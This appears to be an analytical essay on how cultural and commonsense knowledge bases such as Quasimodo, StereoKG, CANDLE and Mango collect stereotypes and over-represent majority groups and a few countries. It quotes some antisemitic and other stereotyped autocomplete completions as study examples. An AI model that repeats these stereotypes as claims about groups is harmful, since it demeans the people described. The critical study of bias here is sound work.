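Researchers knew well before Quasimodo that auto-completion produced stereotypes. Baker and Potts (2013), in *Why do white people have thin lips?*, typed combinations such as "why are blacks" into Google and collected 2,690 suggested questions about 12 social groups. Muslims and Jewish people attracted questions about their appearance or behaviour, and white people about their sexual attitudes. According to Baker's (2013) summary of the results in *In the press*, the groups with the most negative stereotypes were male, black and gay people.

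According to the publisher's press release, Cision's *Don’t be Evil*, Baker and Potts worried that minorities and groups with a history of oppression seemed to be stereotyped most. The high figure for men doesn't fit this very well. They also described how a stereotype can sustain itself. HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds* quotes them as saying that a frequent question probably gets more clicks, which keeps it among the suggestions. A count of searches would then partly reflect Google's earlier suggestions.

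Baker was careful not to claim that everyone who reads such suggestions comes to believe them. Readers can indeed dismiss a suggestion, but Quasimodo's program could not, and it turned the suggestions into candidate assertions. Quasimodo's team collected the suggestions as a source of common sense, but Deshpande and colleagues mention that Rochelle Choenni and colleagues used similar ones in 2021 to study stereotypes in language models.

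Search engines have since hidden many of these suggestions. In May 2013, a German court ruled that Google must ensure its suggestions are not offensive or defamatory, according to *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’* (CASS, 2013), a post from the Lancaster University centre where Baker worked. *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2023) compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and found heavy filtering for religions, peoples, political groups and sexual orientations, and less for age and gender. The engines also differed a good deal. In Leidinger's slides on the study, the most permissive of the three still completed "Why are Jews so" with "cheap" and "rich".

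These filters would probably keep much hostile material out of a new Quasimodo. They would help less with occupations, which are not among the heavily filtered categories. They are also crude, since an engine may offer no suggestions at all for some groups, which removes harmless questions about a religion along with the insults. Someone building a knowledge base cannot see what is missing. In Information Matters' *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026), ordinary users likewise saw the suggestions as the output of an opaque system, and they often asked for their own blocking tools and word filters.

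### Questions from Reddit and Twitter

For StereoKG, Deshpande and colleagues searched Reddit and Twitter rather than using auto-completion, because a search company might filter the topics they wanted to study. They looked for questions beginning with phrases such as "Why are Germans" and "Why don't Muslims", and for statements beginning with phrases such as "Americans are so". On Reddit, they searched general question forums and forums about each group, such as r/germany. They covered five nationalities (American, Chinese, French, German and Indian) and five religious positions (atheism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism).

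The search found 11,259 questions and statements. The researchers used Quasimodo's code to turn the questions into statements, so their data has the same problem with presuppositions. They then used a program to group sentences with similar meanings, which gave 610 clusters of two or more sentences and 6,993 sentences that matched no other. After they extracted triples and discarded faulty ones, 4,722 entries remained.

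Deshpande and colleagues expected clusters to be better evidence of a stereotype than single sentences, since several people had said something similar. Human raters did score entries from clusters higher, but the researchers also kept the single sentences, so many entries may record one person's opinion, which isn't a stereotype unless others share it. To represent each cluster, the program chose the triple that a classifier rated most grammatical, even if other triples in the cluster were more or less harsh.

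The search phrases also shaped the result. "Obsessed" is among the words most closely associated with six of the ten groups: atheists, Christians, Muslims, Americans, Germans and Indians. This is probably because people often complain online by asking "Why are they so obsessed with...?" and the researchers had searched for phrases of that kind, not because these groups are unusually prone to obsession.

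All the material was in English, so the entries on Chinese and Indian people describe what English-speaking users of two websites said about them, which may differ from what people say in Chinese or Hindi. Some of those users were surely Chinese or Indian themselves, especially in forums such as r/india, but you can't tell from a triple whether it came from a joke among compatriots or an outsider's insult.

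### Why people write down the unusual

How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens, a problem researchers call reporting bias. Havasi and colleagues explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people leave out what their listeners already know. Someone who says "I bought groceries" doesn't add that they paid with money. But people do mention unusual things. Romero and colleagues give the example of the pink elephants in Disney's *Dumbo*, which could mislead a program that learned the colour of elephants by counting mentions.

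When people write about groups, this bias leads them to mention differences more than similarities. Most Germans eat breakfast, worry about money and love their children, but hardly anyone writes this down because it is also true of most other people. Writers mention Germans when they have something particular to say about them. A collection drawn from such text will exaggerate how different nations are, even if every sentence in it is true. Crime news adds to the exaggeration, because a terrorist attack produces far more text than millions of uneventful days.

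Some collection methods are more exposed to reporting bias than others. Open Mind Common Sense asked people directly for things so obvious that they take them for granted, which is probably the best remedy for reporting bias in its usual form. GenericsKB lacks this protection because it depends on what somebody thought worth writing on a web page. But the Open Mind Common Sense request also invites people to enter stereotypes, such as what "everybody knows" about lawyers.

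Search questions reveal beliefs that people seldom state, such as that cats purr. But people ask for an explanation when something puzzles or annoys them, so few would ask why lawyers are honest. Search engines also take their suggestions from their more frequent searches, and Razniewski (2021), in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Construction in the Age of Big Data*, acknowledges that these are often about "sensational and untypical issues". Quasimodo includes the corroboration step largely for this reason.

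### How much corroboration can correct

Corroboration by other sources works well against claims that are merely odd. Romero and colleagues give the example "programmers eat python", which presumably confuses the snake with the programming language. Few books or web pages would repeat it, so it should get a low score. An insult that one forum user invented should get a low score for the same reason.

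A popular prejudice can pass the checks because many writers repeat it. Most of the checks test whether words occur together, not whether the author agrees with the claim. An article headed "Are lawyers dishonest? The evidence says no" could count in favour of the triple saying that lawyers are dishonest. Google's snippets are a particularly weak check, because most of the triples came from Google's list of popular searches, and people write web pages to answer those searches.

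The classifier makes this worse because it was a naive Bayes model, which treats each source as independent evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of candidate triples are true, and that each source mentions 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. A mention is then six times as likely for a true triple, so it multiplies the odds that the triple is true by six. The odds start at 1 to 4. One mention raises them to 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%, and a mention in a second source raises them to 36 to 4, or 90%.

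Now suppose the claim is a well-known stereotype, which each source would mention 60% of the time whether or not it is true. The mentions are then no evidence, and the probability should stay at 20%. The classifier can't detect this because it learned from triples of every kind, most of them about animals and objects, so it still multiplies the odds by six for each mention and arrives at 90%. Adding more sources with the same prejudice would raise its estimate further.

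Romero and colleagues could also send Google and Google Books only a limited number of queries a day, so they gave priority to triples that already had strong evidence from other sources. As a result, a claim that people often repeat had more chances to gain support than an obscure one.

The sources differ in which prejudices they contain and how strongly. Wikipedia's editors can delete an unsupported insult, and image tags mostly name visible things, so neither is likely to give much support to claims about people's character. A developer who uses only the highest-ranked triples would therefore probably avoid some slanders. But many harmless statements about character or customs would also lack that support and rank lower too.

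Corroboration therefore removes rare prejudices better than common ones. To correct a common one, a builder would need a source that counts how often something happens rather than how often people mention it, such as a survey of how many Japanese diners leave a tip. No such count exists for "lawyers are dishonest", and collecting more web pages would not provide one.

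## How cultural assertions are drawn from web text and from language models

CANDLE, Mango and the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph were built to record what is particular to each group. Stereotypes are also claims about what is particular to a group, so a method that searches for such claims tends to collect stereotypes too.

### From 8 billion sentences to 60,000 clusters

CANDLE starts from C4, a crawl of 365 million English web articles whose makers had already removed duplicates, computer code and pages with offensive language. Nguyen and colleagues searched it for 272 places (196 of them countries), 14 religions and 100 occupations. For countries and the topic of food, the material shrank like this:

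| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Start | 8 billion sentences |
| 1. Find mentions of a country | 300 million sentences |
| 2. Keep general statements | 13 million sentences |
| 3. Keep statements about food | 769,000 sentences |
| 4. Group sentences with similar meanings | 42,000 clusters |
| 5. Label the clusters with their main concepts | 42,000 clusters, 12,400 concepts |
| 6. Rank and filter the clusters | 8,800 clusters |

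About one sentence in 10,000 passed the first three steps. The first step looks for a country's name, its other names and the words for its inhabitants, so sentences about Germany and about Germans are grouped together.

The second step reuses GenericsKB's rules, which accept "Germans like their currywurst" and reject "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". The researchers dropped some rules where these would have excluded good material. For places, they stopped rejecting sentences that begin with "the", which lets in "The Chinese use chopsticks to eat their food". For traditions, they allowed the past tense, so customs that have died out can also be included.

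The third step keeps statements about food, drinks, clothing, rituals and either traditions (for places and religions) or behaviours (for occupations). A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another estimates the probability that each statement implies a sentence such as "This text is about food". The statement stays if this probability is at least 0.5 and the probability for each unwanted topic, such as politics or business, is no more than 0.3.

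This step probably keeps out more insults than any other, since few insults are about food or clothes. It is less effective for occupations. Of the 224,497 sentences about them, 71% are filed under "other" rather than a named topic. Another 25,152 are filed under behaviours, a topic that could include claims that lawyers are dishonest.

The fourth step clusters sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as variations of "fried rice is a popular Chinese dish." GPT-3 then writes a summary sentence for each of the larger clusters. The fifth step labels a cluster with words that appear in more than 60% of its sentences.

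The last step scores the clusters and keeps at most 500 for each group and topic. It removes any cluster that has no label, repeats one sentence too often or comes from too few websites. One engineer spent a day writing about 200 patterns to filter out advertisements ("the menu") and animals such as German Shepherds. Like Quasimodo's corroboration step, requiring several websites removes private opinions more effectively than it removes clichés.

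Over every group and topic, places account for 41,754 of the roughly 60,000 clusters, occupations for 9,225 and religions for 9,155.

### Ranking by what sets a group apart

If CANDLE ranked clusters by size alone, remarks such as "Chinese food is good" would come out on top. Nguyen and colleagues instead gave each cluster the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- frequency: the number of sentences in the cluster, rescaled so that the smallest cluster for that group and topic gets 0 and the largest gets 1
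- distinctiveness: how rarely sentences about other groups make the same claim
- specificity: the fraction of nouns in the summary sentence
- relevance: the average probability, from the third step, that the sentences are about the topic

Distinctiveness adapts a formula from search engines, which treat a rare word as a better clue to a document's subject than a common one. For a cluster c:

IDF(c) = Σ size(c′) ÷ Σ [size(c′) × σ(c, c′)]

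Both sums run over every cluster c′ on the same topic for the same kind of group, for instance food in all countries. The term σ(c, c′) is 1 if the summaries of c and c′ have a similarity of at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The program hides the groups' names before comparing the summaries, so "Italians drink wine with dinner" would match the same claim about the French. It then takes the logarithm of the formula's result and rescales it to between 0 and 1.

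The numbers in this example are invented. In the imaginary country of Veldia, 95% of people eat rice every day and 5% eat fried grasshoppers. The collection has 100,000 sentences about food in all countries. Veldia's smallest food cluster has 10 sentences and its largest has 310. Rice is a daily food in many countries and appears as one in 10,000 sentences, while eating grasshoppers appears in only 100, all about Veldia. The IDF values are 10 for rice and 1,000 for grasshoppers, and their logarithms are 1 and 3. If the logarithms in the whole collection run from 0 to 4, the program divides them by 4.

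| | Rice every day | Fried grasshoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Veldians who eat it | 95% | 5% |
| Sentences about Veldia | 210 | 100 |
| Frequency | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Distinctiveness | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Final score | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The grasshoppers rank higher than rice, although writers mention them less than half as often and few Veldians eat them. Without distinctiveness, rice would score 0.69 and the grasshoppers 0.57. The calculation doesn't use the percentages in the first row, because they can't be obtained from a web crawl.

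The same arithmetic applies to claims about character. If writers often call Germans disciplined and rarely say it of anyone else, the claim will get a high distinctiveness score whether or not it is true. An insult applied to a dozen nations, such as "lazy", will score lower because the program counts all twelve versions as the same claim. The rule therefore favours stereotypes about a single group over insults applied to many.

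There is still a good reason for the rule. Nguyen and colleagues also asked GPT-3 directly for sentences about 196 countries and 14 religions. On clothing in China, it wrote that people wear coats and scarves in winter to keep warm, which is true and harmless but uninformative. CANDLE includes the more useful fact that brides usually wear red at traditional Chinese weddings.

The researchers also compared the two collections with a guessing game. They gave GPT-3 five assertions about a country, with the country's name removed, and asked it to name the country. It was right 75.4% of the time with CANDLE's assertions and 58.2% with its own. They took this as evidence that CANDLE is more informative, and it probably is. But a list of national clichés would also score well, because the game only requires matching each assertion to the country people associate with it.

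### Mango and the request for contrasts

Three of CANDLE's four authors returned to language models in January 2024, when they built Mango with GPT-3.5. This time they dealt with the blandness by asking for contrasts. Nguyen and colleagues gave the model a concept, such as chopsticks, and asked how different cultures see it. They also gave it a culture, such as Japan, and asked for assertions that compare it with others. Asking about every possible pair of concept and culture would have cost too much and produced many senseless combinations.

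The first round used 19,940 concepts and 286 cultures. The researchers then ran a second round on the thousands of new concepts and cultures that appeared in the answers. They ran each prompt five times at a setting that makes the output more varied. This gave 581,563 different assertions, of which 507,780 passed the filters. The program grouped similar assertions and GPT-3.5 summarised each group in a sentence, which left 167,396 assertions. The whole job cost $112 and took less than five hours.

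People wrote ten examples, and each prompt contained five of them, drawn at random. One of the ten says that cars are important in the US and Germany and "Considered luxury item in poorer countries". It would have appeared in about half the prompts.

The car example is a poor choice for illustrating cultural knowledge, though it is reasonable as economics, since a car costs many more months' pay in Malawi than in Germany. It names two rich countries but puts dozens of poor ones, with little in common except their incomes, into a single group. It also presents a lack of money as an attitude towards cars. A model that follows this pattern will name the countries it can generate the most text about and group the others together. GPT-3.5's answer about chopsticks similarly contrasts Japan with "Western countries", where people consider them exotic. The researchers didn't run the prompts without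 the car example, so the size of its effect is unknown.

One filter was meant to remove overly vague groups. It rejected any assertion whose culture contained a word or phrase from a list that includes "other", "some", "many", "certain" and "parts of". "Poorer countries" would pass, because "poorer" is not on the list. The filter removes claims whose scope the model had limited and keeps those about whole countries. For example, it would reject "some villages in India" but accept "India". The list also includes "and", so the filter, taken literally, would exclude Trinidad and Tobago.

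Nguyen and colleagues wanted assertions that were specific without being unduly stereotyped, and they acknowledged that the qualities they wanted are "sometimes in conflict". In their method, Mango, they assigned this problem to the second stage, which groups and summarises the assertions. Grouping removes repetition but not stereotypes, and Mango has no step for detecting them. The researchers relied partly on OpenAI and other developers having cleaned their training data, and had people rate a sample of the results afterwards. They suggested that users could add a program to detect stereotypes.

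Asking for contrasts makes the conflict worse, because a model that has to give two views of the same thing will produce a difference even where there is hardly any. Summarizing can exaggerate the difference further. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 produced nine versions of the claim that tipping is uncommon in Japan. Fewer than half added that it can seem rude, but the summary attributes this to all nine.

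Mango also ranks assertions by frequency, but measures it differently. CANDLE counts how many sentences on the web contain a claim, while Mango counts how many of GPT-3.5's answers repeat it. Raters judged Mango's most frequent assertions slightly better at avoiding stereotypes than the collection as a whole, even though one would expect clichés to be among them.

### Customs as chains of actions

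Tonga and colleagues objected that CANDLE and Mango record customs as isolated facts, although a custom such as an Indonesian wedding is a series of steps. To build their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, they chose 65 subjects from daily life, including wedding gifts, punctuality and inheritance, and asked GPT-4o for as many if-then statements as possible about each subject in five countries. Every statement had to use one of five relations, which cover what a person must do before an action, its effects on that person or on others, and what that person or others will probably want to do next.

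The program then ran three rounds to extend the statements about what people want to do next. For example, given the statement that a couple's parents will want to meet after the couple get engaged, GPT-4o might add a phone call between the families before the meeting and the choice of a wedding date after it. If a new action was very similar to one already in the graph, the program reused the existing one, which allowed chains to join.

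An unfair statement can spread through such a chain because GPT-4o wrote the later steps to fit the earlier ones. If the first step implies that brides obey their fathers, the next ones probably will too. The program kept up to six continuations of each action for the next round, so one statement could in theory lead to 6, then 36, then 216 more. In practice, the graph has only about 115 English assertions per country and subject.

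The new steps at the end of a chain all describe what people want, so the graph attributes motives to people as well as describing customs. The prompt also required every step to be "deeply rooted in and reflective of the culture", which favours unusual answers much as CANDLE's ranking does. But GPT-4o often wrote "might" or "will likely", and GenericsKB mostly lacks such hedges.

Tonga and colleagues acknowledge they did not focus on detecting or evaluating stereotypes. Native speakers looked for them in a small sample of assertions about weddings and death, but the filters removed only duplicates and badly formed entries. The program discarded duplicates instead of counting them, so the graph also lacks the frequency scores that Mango includes.

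### Other collections that models helped to write

Using a language model to write cultural data is now common. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) examined 320 papers that introduced cultural datasets and found two main approaches. In one, people adapt existing sources such as books and websites. In the other, a model expands or organises material with some human input. Researchers who wanted structured cultural knowledge tended to use models, because such knowledge is hard to get from raw text.

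Extracting claims from a language model is cheap enough to do on a very large scale. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extracted 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. GPTKB is a general knowledge base, but a developer could use the same approach to collect claims about peoples and faiths. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) describes a tool that lets anyone do this with any model and any topic. The tool deliberately keeps false statements because it is meant to show what a model outputs. Mango, too, is probably safest to treat as a record of GPT-3.5's output, including the prejudices in it.

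Some projects have people check the model's work. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to list up to 300 items for each country and topic, such as clothing in Germany. The researchers ranked the items by their popularity in web searches and had local people check only the least popular 30%, keeping a checked item if at least one of three people approved it. Leaving popular items unchecked is reasonable for named things, since a dish that many people search for probably exists, but it would work badly for claims about character, because nobody would check the most popular stereotypes.

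Such collections may also contain little new information. In *Culture Cartography* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 answered questions about customs in Nigeria and Indonesia, and local annotators picked out the good answers. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model from a different company, could already reproduce at least 98% of them. It reproduced only 82% to 85% of the answers that local people wrote themselves when they were free to change the questions. So a second model's agreement about a country adds little evidence, and this presumably holds for clichés as well.

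Models may also make cultures look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) drew on a survey at 125 sites around the world. Its result fits GPT-3's sentences about winter coats better than Mango's contrasts. Prompting a model for differences may correct this tendency, but it can't ensure that the differences are real.

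### Where a claim came from

Every article in C4 comes with its web address, so a developer who doubts one of CANDLE's summaries can look at the sentences behind it and open the pages they came from. A page may show that the writer was joking, or was describing one village in the 1950s. If a site turns out to be hateful, the developer can delete everything that came from it.

A source does not prove an assertion. Pages disappear, and many that remain are wrong. Many users will also read only the summaries, which GPT-3 wrote, and these can drop qualifiers such as "some" or "used to" from the original sentences.

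Mango's assertions have no source pages. In the CANDLE paper, Nguyen and colleagues called knowledge bases taken from language models "inherently problematic" for this reason, and in the Mango paper they list it as a limitation of the method. OpenAI has not described the text it used to train GPT-3.5, and there is no record of which pages led to which answer. If Mango contains an insult, a developer can delete that entry but can't find out which other entries came from the same source.

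One proposal is to search the web for each assertion after the model generates it, and rank the sites that repeat it by how trustworthy they are. This might catch some fabrications, but it finds pages that agree with the model, which may not be the pages it learned from. Some may even have been written by language models.

*GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a collection of 38.4 million triples in which every fact has a "provenance" record. The record shows how the program decided which person or thing a name referred to, but it contains no outside evidence for the claim.

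A few projects give the model source text to work from. For *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), GPT-4o was given 30 highly cited academic articles for each of six countries and wrote ten norms per country, which local annotators reviewed. In *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Context Grounding of Conversations* (2024), a model reads a conversation and describes the social norms behind it. Readers can compare these norms with what the speakers said, but the interpretation is still the model's, and the researchers expected some of it to be made up.

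Reuse can make even a well-sourced claim harder to trace. *CRISP* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to extract and standardise 1,636 norms from three earlier datasets, then had each norm turned into up to three invented social situations. To check a doubtful claim in one of these situations, a reader has to trace it back through the norm and the earlier dataset to whatever evidence there was.

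## Why majority practices and a few countries dominate

A general statement about a country can be inoffensive but wrong about millions of its people. CANDLE's entry that brides usually wear red at traditional Chinese weddings describes a common custom fairly. But China recognises 56 ethnic groups, and they don't all dress their brides in red, so a chatbot that uses this entry may present the majority's custom as everyone's. Other groups hardly appear in the collections, and a filter for insults would catch neither problem.

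### How many entries each group has

Mango has an average of 15 assertions for each group it names, but 9,097 under the label "United States". Nguyen and colleagues list the largest labels of each kind:

| Kind of label | Largest labels in Mango, with number of assertions |
|---|---|
| Countries | United States 9,097; Japan 4,597; India 3,670 |
| World regions | Western countries 5,788; Eastern countries 1,849; Middle Eastern countries 1,059 |
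| Religions | Christianity 142; Islamic countries 121; Hinduism 106 |
| Ethnic groups | Amazonian tribes 143; Inuit communities 101; Maori culture 73 |

Japan has more entries than India, even though India has over ten times as many people. The United States has 64 times as many entries as Christianity. However, some of the American entries presumably describe Christian customs, and other labels may also cover Christians.

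Part of the American lead probably arises because the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for contrasts and let it choose the other side of each one. When they asked about Japan, it wrote one entry on tipping in Japan and another on tipping in the United States. A country that is often used for comparison therefore gains entries from prompts about other countries. Small groups also lose coverage when developers keep only the most frequent assertions. Mango's top 60,000 assertions cover about 8,100 groups and leave out some 3,000 others.

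StereoKG is just as uneven. Deshpande and colleagues collected 1,071 entries on Americans, 842 on Muslims, 823 on Christians, 731 on atheists, 431 on Indians, 277 on Chinese people, 262 on Germans, 138 on French people, 102 on Hindus and 43 on Jews. Hindus have fewer entries than atheists, although there are over a billion Hindus, evidently because English-speaking users of Reddit and Twitter ask about atheists more. A low count in StereoKG may not matter much, because it was meant to collect stereotypes. It matters more in Mango, because a chatbot then has little information to use when a user belongs to that group.

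Builders can even out the numbers by fixing the list of groups in advance. CANDLE searched separately for each of 14 religions and produced about 650 clusters per religion, compared with about 150 per place and 90 per occupation. The Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph has between 6,721 and 8,693 English assertions for each of its five countries because its builders asked GPT-4o about the same subjects for each one. The drawback is that it doesn't cover any other country.

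A fixed list doesn't help if there is little source text. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) drew test sentences about five countries from CANDLE. There were so few about Kenya that they had to discard many about the other four.

Some countries produce far more web text than others. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to link 30.9 billion documents to countries. The documents came from two collections that developers use to train language models. The researchers found material on every cultural topic in every world region they checked, but the amounts differed by a factor of more than 100. Counts ranged from 1.33 billion English documents linked to Britain to 546 in Chichewa linked to Malawi. A web address only roughly indicates where a page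 comes from, and three quarters of the documents had no usable one.

Text about a small country may also come from very few websites. In about a third of the language-country combinations that Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed, one website supplied more than half of the documents. CANDLE discards clusters with too few source websites, which gives some protection against this but also removes true claims that appear on only one local site.

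### The country as the unit of description

Countries are convenient units because governments set traffic rules and school calendars nationally, survey organisations report results by country, and developers often know which country a user is in but seldom know the user's religion or ethnic group.

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises this habit in tests of cultural knowledge. Its examples include SeaExam, which puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and LLM-GLOBE, which treats Arabic as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture", although many Arabic speakers live elsewhere. The same criticism applies to Mango's 5,788 assertions about "Western countries".

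CANDLE's 272 places are countries, continents, world regions and US states. The United States is the only country it divides. All 28 Indian states share one label, so a developer can look up Texas but not Tamil Nadu, which has more than twice as many people.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a country may not be the best indicator of culture, since religion and wealth matter too. However, one of the two works they cite for this, by Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede (2012), found that regions of the same country tend to cluster together in their cultural values. That is a good argument for using national averages to describe values, but it is less convincing for customs, which make up most of CANDLE and Mango. People can care equally about family and still celebrate a birth differently.

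### Regional customs in India

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested how far Indians share everyday customs. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 611 questions on 39 topics in eight areas of life, including food, clothing, money and festivals. They then recruited five people from each of five regions who had spent most of their lives there, and all 25 answered every question.

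A region had an answer if at least four of its five participants said the same thing in substance. GPT-4o made a first judgment and two people checked each one. At least one region had an answer to 515 of the questions, and the researchers kept those. The West had answers to 354, Central India to 348, the North and South to 326 each, and the East to 276. Four of the questions show the range of results:

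| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gift to new parents | Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |
| When shops most often offer discounts | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| Auspicious fabrics for celebrations | Silk | Silk and cotton | No answer | Silk | Silk |
| Whether vehicles may have tinted windows | No | No | No | No | No |

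All five regions had an answer to only 132 of the 515 questions, and they agreed on 52 of these, or 39.4%. Those 52 are about 10% of all the questions, though the abstract presents the share as 39.4%. Agreement was lowest for festivals and rituals, where all five regions gave the same answer to two of 109 questions.

The 10% figure exaggerates the differences between regions, because five people per region is a small sample. If 80% of people in every region follow a custom, at least four of a region's five participants would name it about 74% of the time, but this would happen in all five regions only about 22% of the time. The study could easily miss a custom that most Indians share.

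The 39.4% figure largely avoids this problem, since it leaves out questions for which at least one region had no answer. But the researchers matched answers strictly, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as a disagreement. Pairs of regions agreed more often, from 60.1% of the time for the South and East to 68.3% for the North and Central India. Some differences are plainly real. When asked about harvest festival games, participants in the South named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, and those in Central India named kite flying.

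The researchers then gave eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79 multiple-choice questions on which the regions differed. The questions didn't mention a region. If the models had no preference, they would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time. They chose Central India's between 24.7% and 28.8% of the time and the North's between 22.4% and 26.1%. Most chose the West's and East's answers less often than expected.

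Madhusudan and colleagues attribute this to Bollywood films, the dominance of Hindi in Indian web text, and the way models break up words in other Indian languages. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. The regions also have different populations, so a model that names the most common practice in India should not choose each region equally often.

The models were not much more accurate about the regions they favoured than about others. When a question named the region, they gave a fully correct answer between 13.4% and 20.9% of the time, with only small differences between regions. Most other answers were partly correct. In a sample of 100 of these from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 fell short only because they added too much, so the low scores reflect wordiness as well as gaps in knowledge.

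### Minorities within a region

A regional answer can hide a minority's customs just as a national one can. About one Indian in seven is Muslim, so a group of five participants would on average include fewer than one Muslim. A custom that only Muslims follow would almost never get the four votes it needed. The researchers acknowledge that they did not analyse religion, caste, gender or differences between city and countryside. They also recruited online, which probably favoured English speakers.

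*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examines caste and religion. For four Indian states, it compares the castes in a language model's stories about weddings and deaths with the castes in the population. The General castes, those outside the official categories for disadvantaged groups, appeared far too often. Even when the prompt asked for diversity, their share of the wedding stories exceeded their share of the population by 26 percentage points in Tamil Nadu and 22 in Uttar Pradesh. If the builder of a knowledge base asked a model with the same bias for assertions about Indian weddings, the model would probably describe the weddings of these castes.

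The problem also occurs in countries smaller than India. For *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,132 questions about the 13 regions of metropolitan France and tested 35 language models on them. The models' scores differed from region to region.

Mango's makers wanted groups narrower than countries, such as "French people of North-African descent". Tonga and colleagues tested their graph partly on questions about 11 Indonesian provinces, although the graph treats Indonesia as one place. Finer labels would help in both cases, but each labelled group would still have a majority and a minority. Builders would also have less text for each label, so one writer's opinion could count for more.

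### Why raters favour the familiar

Builders of commonsense knowledge bases usually pay people online to judge a sample of the assertions. One measure in CANDLE's evaluation was "commonality", for which raters said whether they had heard a claim before. Nguyen and colleagues used it to compare CANDLE with other collections, but not to decide which entries to keep.

A set of 225 assertions about rituals in the United States and India received the highest commonality score, 1.22 out of 2, compared with 1.15 for CANDLE. Nguyen and colleagues explained that most workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they hired their raters, come from those two countries and would know the customs, which partly accounts for the high score.

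CANDLE's own results follow a similar pattern. It scored 1.15 for commonality and 1.50 for plausibility on assertions about five well-known countries (the United States, China, India, Germany and France), but 0.89 and 1.25 on a sample from all 196 countries. The lower scores may mean that the entries on less famous countries are worse or that the raters knew less about those countries, although raters were encouraged to search the web when unsure about plausibility.

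For Mango, the researchers asked raters whether an assertion represented cultural knowledge, instead of asking about commonality. They also asked how well the raters knew the cultures. Some 42% said they were very familiar with them, 37% somewhat familiar and 21% not familiar. The first figure looks high, because Mango's overall counts suggest that only about 23 of the 300 sampled assertions would have been about the United States or India. Some raters may have counted knowing a country's reputation as knowing its customs. Nguyen and colleagues caution that familiarity doesn't guarantee good judgments.

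Clichés also score well when raters are asked whether they have heard a claim before. The three students who rated StereoKG had heard 29% of the claims that came from several similar posts, but only 13% of those that came from a single post. A small minority's little-known custom would score low on this question even if every member followed it.

### English and native languages

Tonga and colleagues expected GPT-4o to describe a culture best in that culture's language. They extracted assertions about four countries in both English and the local language, and two native speakers from each country judged a sample for cultural relevance and correctness. An assertion was culturally relevant if it was specific to the country, and correct if its two actions were valid and the link between them made sense.

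| Country | Culturally relevant: English | Culturally relevant: native language | Correct: English | Correct: native language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 56.9% | 13.4% | 89.2% | 82.8% |
| China | 80.8% | 59.1% | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Japan | 72.7% | 55.9% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Indonesia | 40.0% | 42.1% | 81.0% | 70.7% |

English scored higher on relevance for every country except Indonesia, where the small difference could easily be due to chance. A correct assertion can still score low on relevance. England's assertions scored 96.6% for correctness but only 40.0% for relevance, because people elsewhere do many of the same things. The result for Egypt therefore doesn't mean that 87% of the Arabic assertions were false. Neither measure shows how many people in a country follow a custom.

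The low Egyptian score may be partly due to the researchers' use of Modern Standard Arabic. It is the formal written language of all the Arab countries, so GPT-4o may have written about Arabs in general. Similarly, Eriksson and colleagues compared models with a survey of everyday norms in which Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently. None of four recent models reproduced the difference, whether the prompt was in Arabic or English. A shared language can't be the whole explanation, since Japanese is closely tied to one country and English still did better there.

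English text about Egypt may also be more specific because much of it addresses foreigners and focuses on what they would find unusual. If so, a high relevance score partly reflects an outsider's view. The ratings can't show whether this happened.

The raters were also a narrow group. Each had lived in the country for at least ten years, spoke good English and had two parents who were natives living there. All ten had a university degree. These rules ensured that the raters knew the country well, but the rules also excluded the children of immigrants. Two graduates are also unlikely to notice every error about poor or minority households.

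The assertions with higher ratings were not always more useful. When Tonga and colleagues gave smaller models the assertions along with multiple-choice questions in English, the native-language assertions raised average scores by 1.0 point on Indonesian culture and 0.4 on Arab culture. The English assertions raised the Indonesian score by 0.8 points and lowered the Arab score by 0.7. The differences are small, but they give builders a reason to keep extracting knowledge in local languages.

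### Which country models treat as the default

In 2024, Shen and colleagues took general statements from GenericsKB, such as "Accidents can happen to anyone", and asked eight language models to choose where each was most likely to be true: China, India, Iran, Kenya or the United States. There was no right answer, so an unbiased model would have chosen each country about equally often. Overall, the models chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya. GPT-4, the strongest of them, chose the United States 59% of the time, Kenya 12% and Iran 1%.

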